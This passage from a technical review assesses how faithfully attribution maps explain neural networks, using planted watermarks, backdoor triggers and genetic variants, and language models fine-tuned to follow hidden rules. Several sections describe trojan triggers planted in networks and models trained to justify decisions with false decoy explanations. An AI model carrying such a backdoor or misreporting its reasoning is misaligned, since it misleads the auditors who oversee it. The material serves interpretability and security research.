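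The network can also use the absence of a timestamp as evidence that an image is "healthy". Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to the corner as correct in every image, even when the corner is empty. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, attribution to either place counts as correct for both classes, since a network might use only one of them.

The argument proves that the network uses the altered region, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses other regions too. For example, Zhou and colleagues tested an alteration that darkens the centre of a photograph. A network could detect this by comparing the centre with the edges. The edges would then be suppressor variables, and a faithful map would highlight them too. A watermark is a better test because a network can recognise it without the rest of the image.

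### Altered photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on photographs of birds, using pairs of species that networks tend to confuse. They relabelled the photographs with $r = 0.5$ and altered only those with the positive label. The alterations were blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels and a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

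For these 70 networks, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region, but no method consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and otherwise predicts the negative class. Methods such as LIME, which hide parts of the image, can remove a watermark but can hardly add one. Attribution maps for negative predictions may therefore be especially misleading.

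They also checked whether the scores changed when the network's reliance changed. The network's accuracy can rise during training only if the network relies more on the alteration, so attribution to the altered region should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. This is good evidence that SHAP was tracking the network in that case, because the images stayed the same while the network changed. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more attribution, which is a drawback in practice because people most need help finding the small artefacts they would overlook.

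In another experiment, they raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the natural content became useful again. Shapley values offer one standard for how attribution should then change. Suppose that the network is perfectly accurate. On its own, the altered region raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If the natural content is already available, it raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 1. The average of these two gains is at least $(1.5 - r)/2$, out of a total gain of 0.5, so the region's share is at least

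$$\frac{(1.5 - r)/2}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

This is 100% at $r = 0.5$ and 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores for the watermark declined as expected, but no method showed this trend for the other alterations. The standard divides up the network's accuracy, while SHAP divides up its output, so the mismatch is not strictly an error.

The same construction works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks used attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the review. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. In a network with over 97% accuracy, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

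### Pairs of networks with different priorities

Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM, requires knowing only that a feature matters more to one network than to another, or more than the pixels it replaces, not how much attribution the feature should get. It is designed to expose false positives, which are high attribution scores for features that matter little.

Yang and Kim pasted objects from 10 classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from 10 classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting 100,000 images include every pairing of object class and scene class. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. When they removed the objects, the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object network's fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing. A dog should therefore get much more attribution in the object network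 than in the scene network.

BAM makes three comparisons.

| Comparison | Correct result | How the methods did |
|---|---|---|
| The same image in both networks | The object gets more attribution in the object network | Of the input attribution methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, and the plain gradient only a small one |
| The scene network, with and without the object | The object gets less attribution than the scenery it covers | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were right most often |
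| One network, with and without a dog that barely affects its output | Attribution to that area changes by less than 10% | Apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods failed on over 80% of images |

Each comparison is needed because a method can pass one for the wrong reason. For example, a method that always produced the same map would pass the third comparison but fail the first.

For a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog from those images reduced accuracy on them from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, a dog gave no clue to the class, and removing it reduced accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its importance. Guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed, and the dog's outline stayed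 visible in all its maps. This method is a gradient variant that passes only positive signals backwards.

The third comparison is the weakest. Yang and Kim created a dog that barely affects the output by adjusting its pixels until the network gave nearly the same scores with and without it. Some of those pixels may still raise the output while others lower it by the same amount. They kept only positive attributions, so a map that correctly marked the pixels raising the output would count as a false positive.

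Zhou and colleagues also object that Yang and Kim tested the object network on objects against a plain grey background. Such images are out of distribution, so the results may not show what the network uses in ordinary images. They further object that a cut-out leaves an outline, so a dog-shaped hole in the background still reveals that the object was a dog. Neither objection applies to removing the dog from a scene, because this restores the original photograph. The evidence that objects matter little to the scene network is therefore sound.

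### Hidden triggers as ground truth

Research on computer security offers another way to plant a feature. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden association that an attacker creates by tampering with a network's training data, so that the network gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Researchers who plant the trigger themselves know that a map of that answer should highlight it.

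Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of objects. The triggers were small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, or everyday objects that appeared naturally in photographs. Adding a patch to new images produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time. This edit test shows that the network relied on the patches, and it doesn't depend on any attribution method.

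They then ran 16 attribution methods on images with patch triggers, using two networks. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The test images already contained the trigger, which made the test easier. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor would probably have no such image.

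The score favours methods such as occlusion, which covers whole blocks of pixels and so produces maps with solid areas that resemble the mask. If the patch covers 8% of the image and a map marks a random tenth of the patch's pixels and nothing else, every marked pixel is correct, but the map's correlation with the mask is only about 0.3. A faithful map may also score lower because it leaves out parts of the patch that the network does not need.

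Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with very small features, very large features and sets of features. They also expect planted triggers to be easier to find than real faults, because networks learn the triggers unusually strongly. But they do not regard failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a method is useless.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, set out four criteria for a trustworthy benchmark:

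- The test must not change the model that the maps are meant to explain.
- The test must not use inputs unlike those the model was trained on.
- There must be a correct answer to compare the maps with.
- The score must change when the map gets better or worse.

The first two criteria often conflict. Deleting pixels produces images unlike those the model was trained on. Retraining on such images fixes this but produces a different model. The third criterion is also harder to meet than it seems. In one benchmark built from computer-generated scenes, the objects cast shadows, so a network can get information about an object from pixels outside it.

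Their own benchmark, BackX, starts with an image that contains a trigger. It replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean version. If the map is right, this removes the trigger, and the network should return to its original prediction. These replacements disturb the image less than grey squares would. Planting the backdoor changes the network, but this does not violate the first criterion because the maps explain the changed network.

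Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4 and other benchmarks between 2 and 3. These ratings are weak evidence because they designed BackX themselves, but their criteria are useful for finding faults in other tests. For instance, measuring the share of attribution that falls on a planted region only partly meets the fourth criterion, because a map that puts all its attribution on one pixel of the region scores 100%, the same as a map that marks exactly the pixels the network uses.

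### A watermark that attracts attribution whether or not it is informative

The benchmarks so far mostly test whether a map highlights a feature that the network uses. *Feature salience* (February 2026) adds the necessary control by testing whether the map also highlights that feature when the feature gives no information about the label.

The researchers used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, and added a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some of them. They trained 25 networks in each of three settings, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a shortcut for telling them apart. In the balanced setting, half of each class had it, and in the third setting, none did. They tested the networks on new images from all three settings. The table gives the average AUC.

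| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images lost much of their accuracy once the watermark stopped predicting the class, while those trained on balanced images were equally accurate whether or not it did. The drop in accuracy shows, without relying on any attribution map, that the first group had been using the watermark.

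The researchers then made two versions of every test image, with and without the watermark, and mapped both. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which approximates Shapley values with gradients), two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, which runs a network's operations roughly in reverse. They scored each map by the average attribution per pixel on the watermark $W$, divided by the average over all $d$ pixels:

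$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |A_i|}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |A_i|}$$

A value of 2 means a watermark pixel gets twice the attribution of an average pixel. The next table gives the averages for watermarked pictures of cats.

| Method | Trained on confounded images | Trained on balanced images | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
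| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon variant | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta variant | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (ignores the network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On test images without the watermark, the five methods gave the same area scores between 0.99 and 1.24. Adding the watermark raised the scores in every setting, most of all in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in scores, depending on the method, and 39% for the edge filter. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in random positions.

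The researchers conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test image, largely regardless of the model. The practical part of this conclusion is well supported. Someone who saw a highlighted watermark could hardly tell whether the network used it as a shortcut.

The claim that the maps barely depend on the model is less secure. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked images, with AUC falling from 0.90 to as low as 0.85. The unfamiliar watermark evidently affected their output, so a faithful map could well highlight it. The networks trained on balanced images may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the image content beneath it. The researchers could have settled this by measuring how much each network's output changed between the versions of an image with and without the watermark, but they instead reported accuracy over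 whole test sets.

### Brightness, reference inputs and lost signs

Part of the effect comes from how the image is coded as numbers. Normally 0 stands for black and 1 for the brightest value. The researchers repeated the experiment with the coding reversed, which doesn't change how the picture looks. The networks were as accurate as before, but watermarks now lowered the relative importance under Gradient SHAP and the epsilon variant of LRP. They also lowered it under integrated gradients, except in the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta variant of LRP still gave watermarks more attribution.

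A likely reason is that integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the reference, which is 0 by default. If a watermark brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8 and the average gradient stays the same, the score becomes 1.6 times as high. With the coding reversed, the pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.2, and the score drops to 0.4 times its value without the watermark. The reference also changes, because 0 is black in one coding and white in the other. The natural reference for measuring the watermark's contribution is the same image without it, but only someone who already suspects the watermark would choose that.

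A second experiment, on images of animals and vehicles, altered the brightness of whole images. In the confounded setting, the researchers darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these images reached an AUC of 0.97, which dropped to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. The researchers measured how much attribution went to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. For every method except deconvolution, lightness received more attribution in brighter images and less in darker ones in all three training settings, even though a dark image was just as informative as a bright one. Deconvolution responded to both darkening and lightening only in the confounded setting, as a method that tracks informative features should, although it had done no better than the other methods on watermarks.

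The study also used only two-class tasks and small convolutional networks. It ran the methods with their default settings, as many people do, but better settings might give better maps. It also took the absolute value of every score. In a confounded network, the watermark is evidence for "dog", so its scores should mostly have the same sign, while in a balanced network, positive and negative scores might cancel out. The measure cannot detect this difference, because scores of +1 and +1 have the same average absolute value as scores of +1 and −1.

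In other benchmarks, planted features that stand out, such as watermarks and patches, may make attribution methods look better than they are. *Feature salience* recommends planting informative features that blend into the background. But salience cannot explain all the earlier successes, because in the bird experiments SHAP's attribution to the watermark rose during training while the watermark stayed the same.

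### The horse and the watermark

One of the best-known successes of attribution maps involved a very similar watermark. In 2019, Lapuschkin and others examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. *Feature salience* recounts that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than the other. The researchers credited LRP with revealing that the classifier relied on the watermark.

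With the same LRP settings, the new experiments reproduced the high attribution to a watermark, both in confounded networks and in networks trained on data where the watermark did not predict the class. The horse map would therefore probably have looked similar if the classifier had not used the watermark as a clue to the class. The map was useful because it led people to look at the watermark and discover that it was unevenly distributed across classes. This makes reliance on the watermark plausible, because it shows that the watermark was informative. One could test reliance directly by pasting the watermark into pictures of cars and checking whether the classifier then predicts "horse".

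The story is still a fair example of using a map to find something to investigate, but not of using one as proof. A single success cannot show how often LRP would highlight an equally conspicuous mark that did not affect the model's output.

### Genetic variants planted in biobank data

Genetic data have far more features than people can inspect, though they lack the edges and bright areas of images. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants. The data came from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. For each variant, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer form.

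They added 400 artificial variants of four kinds. Each copy of an additive variant goes with a similar difference in height. One copy of a dominant variant has the same effect as two, while a recessive variant has an effect only when there are two copies. The last 100 variants formed 50 interacting pairs, in which neither variant alone is appreciably related to height but the combination is. All the effects were weak, with target correlations between 0.018 and 0.070.

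Reynolds and Pan ranked the variants by absolute attribution score, averaged over about 33,000 people held out from training. Recall is the share of planted variants ranked in the top 1%, and a random ranking would score 0.01. For comparison, they ran a standard genetic association test, which examines one variant at a time and does not use the network.

| Ranking method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting pairs |
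|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT performed almost the same as integrated gradients. The most impressive result was for variants in interacting pairs. The attribution methods ranked a fifth of these variants in the top 1%, while the association test ranked none of them there. The test's score depends only on the data, like an edge filter's output, so the attribution methods must have got this information from the network.

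The low recall of integrated gradients for dominant variants probably has the same cause as its preference for bright pixels. The reference was the most common genotype, and only 10% to 14% of people carried a given dominant variant. Everyone else was at zero distance from the reference, so their score was zero. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, which moves everyone away from the reference, and recall rose from 0.39 to 0.99.

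A more basic problem with recall as a measure of faithfulness is that the network may not use all the planted variants. Reynolds and Pan call these variants causal, but they generated them from the participants' actual heights, which only makes them informative about height. This benchmark has no equivalent of the limit $p^*$, because the network can predict height to some extent from the real variants. If the network never learned a recessive variant, a faithful method would rank that variant low, and the benchmark would count this as a miss.

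To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys. They made the decoys by shuffling real genetic data between people, which removes any link with height. Real variants without a link to height should reach the top ranks about as often as decoys do, so the estimate is

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top ranks}}{\text{real variants in the top ranks}}$$

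The top 1% contained 11,703 variants. The gradient's precision of 0.92 corresponds to about 900 decoys among them, and integrated gradients' precision of 0.77 corresponds to about 2,200. SmoothGrad raised the precision of integrated gradients to 0.85. A highly ranked decoy is not always an attribution error, because a network can learn chance patterns in its training data and rely on a decoy. Neighbouring variants also tend to be inherited together, so a real variant can rank highly because it is close to one that affects height, and the precision estimate counts it as a success.

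The third measure was stability across ten networks trained with different random choices. For a typical variant, the standard deviation of its score was 38% to 46% of its mean, and the gradient was the most stable method. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, as with other rankings of correlated features.

Reynolds and Pan combined recall, precision and stability into one score. The plain gradient scored highest, at 0.66. The three more elaborate methods scored about 0.64 with SmoothGrad and 0.53 without it. The gradient's narrow lead depends on how the measures are combined, since the smoothed methods had slightly higher recall (0.61, compared with about 0.59 for the plain gradient).

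These figures are a reasonable guide for a geneticist who wants a list of variants associated with height. To test faithfulness, researchers would also need to shuffle each planted variant among the test participants and measure how much the network's predictions change. They could then score the methods only on the variants the network uses.

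## Language models trained to follow known rules

Researchers can train a language model to follow a whole decision rule instead of planting a single feature, then check whether attribution maps highlight the parts of the text that the rule uses. They must first decide what a score for a piece of text refers to.

### Scores for tokens, fields and sentences

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of learned numbers. The gradient therefore gives each token a list of numbers, which we have to reduce to one score. If the list is (3, −3), the token looks irrelevant if we take the average, which is 0, but important if we take the list's length as a vector, which is about 4.2.

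We also have to choose an output to explain. For a yes-or-no question, this can be the difference $\Delta$ between the raw scores, or logits, of "yes" and "no". Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, and $G$ for a group of tokens such as a sentence or one field of a form. Then one common choice is

$$A_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2, \qquad A_G = \sum_{t \in G} A_t$$

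The sum favours groups with more tokens. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead score whole sentences directly, because a single token is ambiguous out of context (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*).

### Long answers and written reasoning

When the output is a long answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, one option is to explain all of it at once. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does this by using the log-probability of the whole answer as the output:

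$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The formula also shows a complication that classifiers do not have. Every token the model writes becomes an input for the tokens after it.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A map for "noir" may highlight "Le chien est", since those words help predict the next one. A map meant to show where the meaning of "noir" came from should highlight "black". Both maps can be correct. The first can score words the model has already generated, while the second holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt.

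Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients and the model OLMoE. The model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Someone using such a map to investigate a false statement in a summary could conclude that the source document hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. The scores also depended on whether the method explained a token's logit, probability or log-probability, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. A faithfulness test therefore has to measure the same output that the map explains, and alter only the tokens that could receive scores.

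On OLMoE, integrated gradients also fails to satisfy completeness, the axiom that the scores sum to the change in output, which it normally satisfies. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and the output can jump when this selection changes. Gradients do not capture these jumps. With 200 steps along the path, the sum of the scores differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%, or 17% when Nguyen held the selection fixed. Nguyen points out that the theorem about complete and linear methods then no longer applies, but that alone is no reason to trust the map. Better evidence is that deleting tokens in the order of their scores affected the output more than random deletion did for 91% of the explained tokens.

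When a model writes out its reasoning, it may copy a fact from the prompt and base its answer on the copy. A method that scores only the prompt then gives the original fact little credit. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace these indirect routes. If 90% of an answer's attribution goes to one reasoning step, and 80% of that step's attribution goes to a passage in the prompt, the passage receives $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of the answer's attribution through that step, even if its direct score is zero.

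*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations, tracing each of the model's replies back to earlier turns. On one dataset, this raised the share of correct source turns found from 18% to 87% when the scores came from attention weights. But a scorer that compares the meanings of texts without looking inside the model, a baseline like the edge filter for images, also improved from 39.8% to 76.5%. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses tasks that hide the needed evidence in a long text, and reports the best recovery of that evidence across six of them. The model can reasonably be expected to use the hidden passage, but these tasks do not establish what else it uses.

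### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed an influential way to test attribution on text. They took datasets of film reviews and online comments and planted artificial tokens that determined the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- With a single token, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" count only if a third special token is also present.
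- With an ordered pair, both tokens appear, and the first one gives the label.

The modified datasets were 20% larger than the originals, and every added example contained the shortcut. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that the token would not predict the label by itself.

They then checked that the models used the shortcut. On new texts whose labels depended only on it, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, and models trained on the original data scored 50%. Finally, they checked whether the attribution methods ranked the shortcut's $k$ tokens first. If $S$ is the set of these tokens and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, the measure is

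$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap S|}{k}$$

averaged over the test texts. The table gives the results for long film reviews. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older type of network for sequences.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
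| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word token as reference | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The length of the gradient vector worked best for BERT but poorly for the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Averaging the vector's entries instead ruined the method for BERT, probably because positive and negative entries cancel, as (3, −3) averages to zero. A method's success on one-token shortcuts also poorly predicted its success on two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend testing a method on the type of model and shortcut one expects to encounter.

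The two checks are less conclusive for the two-token shortcuts. A model that ignored the third token and used only "#0" and "#1" would still get every test text right. Training on ordinary examples with a single special token should have discouraged this, but the checks do not confirm that it did. A precision of 0.50 might therefore mean either that the method missed a token or that the LSTM did not use it. Testing the models on texts with only one of the tokens would have shown which explanation was correct.

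Artificial tokens that never occur in ordinary text are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, instead used actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the shortcut appeared in 0.3% of the training data, inserting the name associated with bad reviews reduced accuracy on good ones from 84% to 54%. They then compared that name's attribution scores with those of a random name in the same reviews, to control for methods that highlight any actor's name. Integrated gradients distinguished the two kinds of name less well than LIME or the researchers' own method, which traces the contributions of individual attention heads. They designed that method after studying how these models process the names, so it needs to be tested on other shortcuts.

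### Pando: hidden rules with true, false or missing explanations

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind on language models. It addresses a problem that image benchmarks do not have. An auditor can ask a language model why it made a decision, and if the answer is true, a tool that reads the model's internal workings may add nothing. The tool is most valuable when the model gives no explanation or a false one.

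In the car-purchase scenario, a model reads a description of a car and answers "yes" or "no" to buying it. The description has ten fields. Five have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition), and five are numbers (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A one-field rule might be to buy the car if its condition is "used". The other two scenarios concern choosing films and violating a safety policy.

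Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models with over 95% accuracy. They trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, for a total of 720. A third of the models learned to give only the decision. Another third added a true explanation, such as "yes, because condition = Used". The rest gave the correct decision but explained it with a decoy rule that used entirely different fields.

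To confirm which fields a model relies on, the researchers changed one field at a time, 10,000 times, while keeping the others fixed. A field counted as relevant if changing it altered the decision more than 1% of the time. The benchmark with planted genetic variants had no such check.

The test itself has four steps:

1. The model makes decisions about ten randomly chosen cars.
2. One tool analyses the model on the same ten inputs.
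3. Another language model, GPT-5.1, reads the decisions and the tool's output and writes down the rule it infers.
4. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cars, and the score is how often it matches the original model's decisions.

Only the tool's output differs between methods, so a tool has to provide information that the ten examples do not. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

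$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^*(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ once everything else is known. If a true explanation already reveals the rule, this is zero and so is the possible gain.

### Relevance patching and its competitors

The most successful tool adapts a technique for studying a model's internal parts. Activation patching runs a model on two inputs, copies one component's activations from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each component. Gradients can estimate all the effects at once but are often noisy in deep networks. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced them with coefficients $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation. For a component with activations $n(x)$ on the original input and $n(x')$ on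 the second one, the estimated effect is

$$\bigl(n(x') - n(x)\bigr)^{\top} \rho$$

The backward pass that computes $\rho$ treats some quantities, such as attention weights, as constants. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, estimates based on $\rho$ had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects of patching, compared with 0.006 for the gradient version. Pando uses the modified backward pass without a second input. It adds up the lengths of the token vectors within each field.

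The competing tools included the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features with short text descriptions. Circuit tracing maps how such features influence each other. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Information in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
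|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with a search over decision trees instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true and worst when they were false. Relevance patching helped whether explanations were true, false or missing, and it helped most when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, it led by about 10 points when explanations were missing or false.

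The last row is a baseline for judging these gains. It comes from a program that generates many decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. The program uses no information from inside the model, but it is given the fact that the rule is a decision tree. It did almost as well as relevance patching on false explanations.

The tools differed more in how well they identified the fields. Zhong and colleagues used the $F_1$-score to compare the fields in the inferred rule with the relevant ones. Without explanations, relevance patching reached 78.4%, 16.8 points more than examples alone, while the search over trees reached 68.0%. Relevance patching's advantage over examples alone grew to 22.7 points for rules with four fields, although every tool then predicted only about 57% to 61% of decisions. A tree with four fields has 15 branching points,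 and ten examples are too few to work out all the thresholds. The $F_1$-score is the more relevant result for someone checking a model for unjustified features, because the fields matter more for that purpose than the thresholds.

### What the scores respond to

Zhong and colleagues also examined the scores directly, without GPT-5.1. They used the five two-valued fields in 80 car-purchase models and asked how much of the variation in scores three facts could explain. The first is which field it is, the second its value, and the third whether the model's rule uses it. The contribution of the third is

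$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(\text{field, value, in rule}) - R^2(\text{field, value})$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the listed facts explain.

| Tool | Which field | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
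| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

A logit-lens score depends largely on which field is being scored, such as colour or brand, and hardly at all on whether the model uses that field to decide. A relevance-patching score depends far more on whether the field is in the rule than on either of the other two facts. By comparison, a watermark's role in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the image experiments. The relevance-patching result is strong evidence that the method tracks what these models rely on.

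The low figures for sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret. The researchers scored each field by looking for features whose text descriptions mention it. The descriptions of features ranked by gradient almost never mentioned anything about cars. This shows that the descriptions are of little use to an auditor, but the features themselves might still contain information about the rule.

Even when relevance patching achieves a high figure, some of its maps can be hard to read. One model approves a car only if it is used. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave the condition a score of 7.85 and the price 6.82, although the price is irrelevant. The condition ranks first but receives only 23% of the total attribution. Across the car-purchase models, price averaged 7.3 when the rule did not use it, compared with 1.8 for colour, probably because prices take up more tokens, which increases the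 sum. The variance decomposition allows for these differences between fields, but an auditor with a single model cannot know what an unused field would normally score.

Another model bases its decision only on fuel economy and rejects the more economical cars. For a rejected car that gets 35 miles per gallon, fuel economy scored 43.1 and the next-highest field scored 17.0. For an approved car that gets 30 miles per gallon, fuel economy scored 2.5 and ranked fourth, behind price, horsepower and year. Someone who looked only at that map would have suspected the wrong fields, but fuel economy clearly ranked first when scores were averaged over ten cars.

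### How far the results apply

Zhong and colleagues name several limits of Pando. It uses synthetic rules and a model with only two billion parameters, and the description states every relevant field. In practice, a model might rely on something that the text only implies, such as an applicant's social class. Pando also chooses inputs at random, whereas a real auditor could try a car, see the decision and then change one detail. Such edits might reveal the rule without any attribution method. Finally, the accuracy figures partly depend on how well GPT-5.1 uses the tool's output.

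The researchers argue that the failures are still informative, since a tool that doesn't help in such a simple setting is unlikely to help in a harder one. This is reasonable for the tools as tested. But the sparse autoencoders were made for the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned versions, and autoencoders adapted to those versions might do better. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which should have kept the models closer to the original, made no significant difference.

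The successes may not carry over to rules that don't depend on particular words. In *MetaBackdoor*, a 2026 security study, integrated gradients highlighted a planted trigger word, but when the trigger was the length of the text, they highlighted the words around the point where the text became long enough. The model's behaviour changes at those words, but a reader couldn't tell from the map that length is the cause.

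## Tests on ordinary trained models: removing features and randomising weights

Hand-built networks and planted features let researchers check attribution maps against a known answer, but a hospital wants to know whether the maps for its own network are right. Removal tests need no known answer, so they can be run on any trained network. They remove the pixels that a map highlights. If those pixels matter to the network, its output should change.

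### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels from an image in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and record the class score after each step. With a good map the output falls early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map gives a large area. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compute both areas as averages over $L$ steps:

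$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{+k})$$

Here $x^{-k}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $x^{+k}$ is the empty image after $k$ additions.

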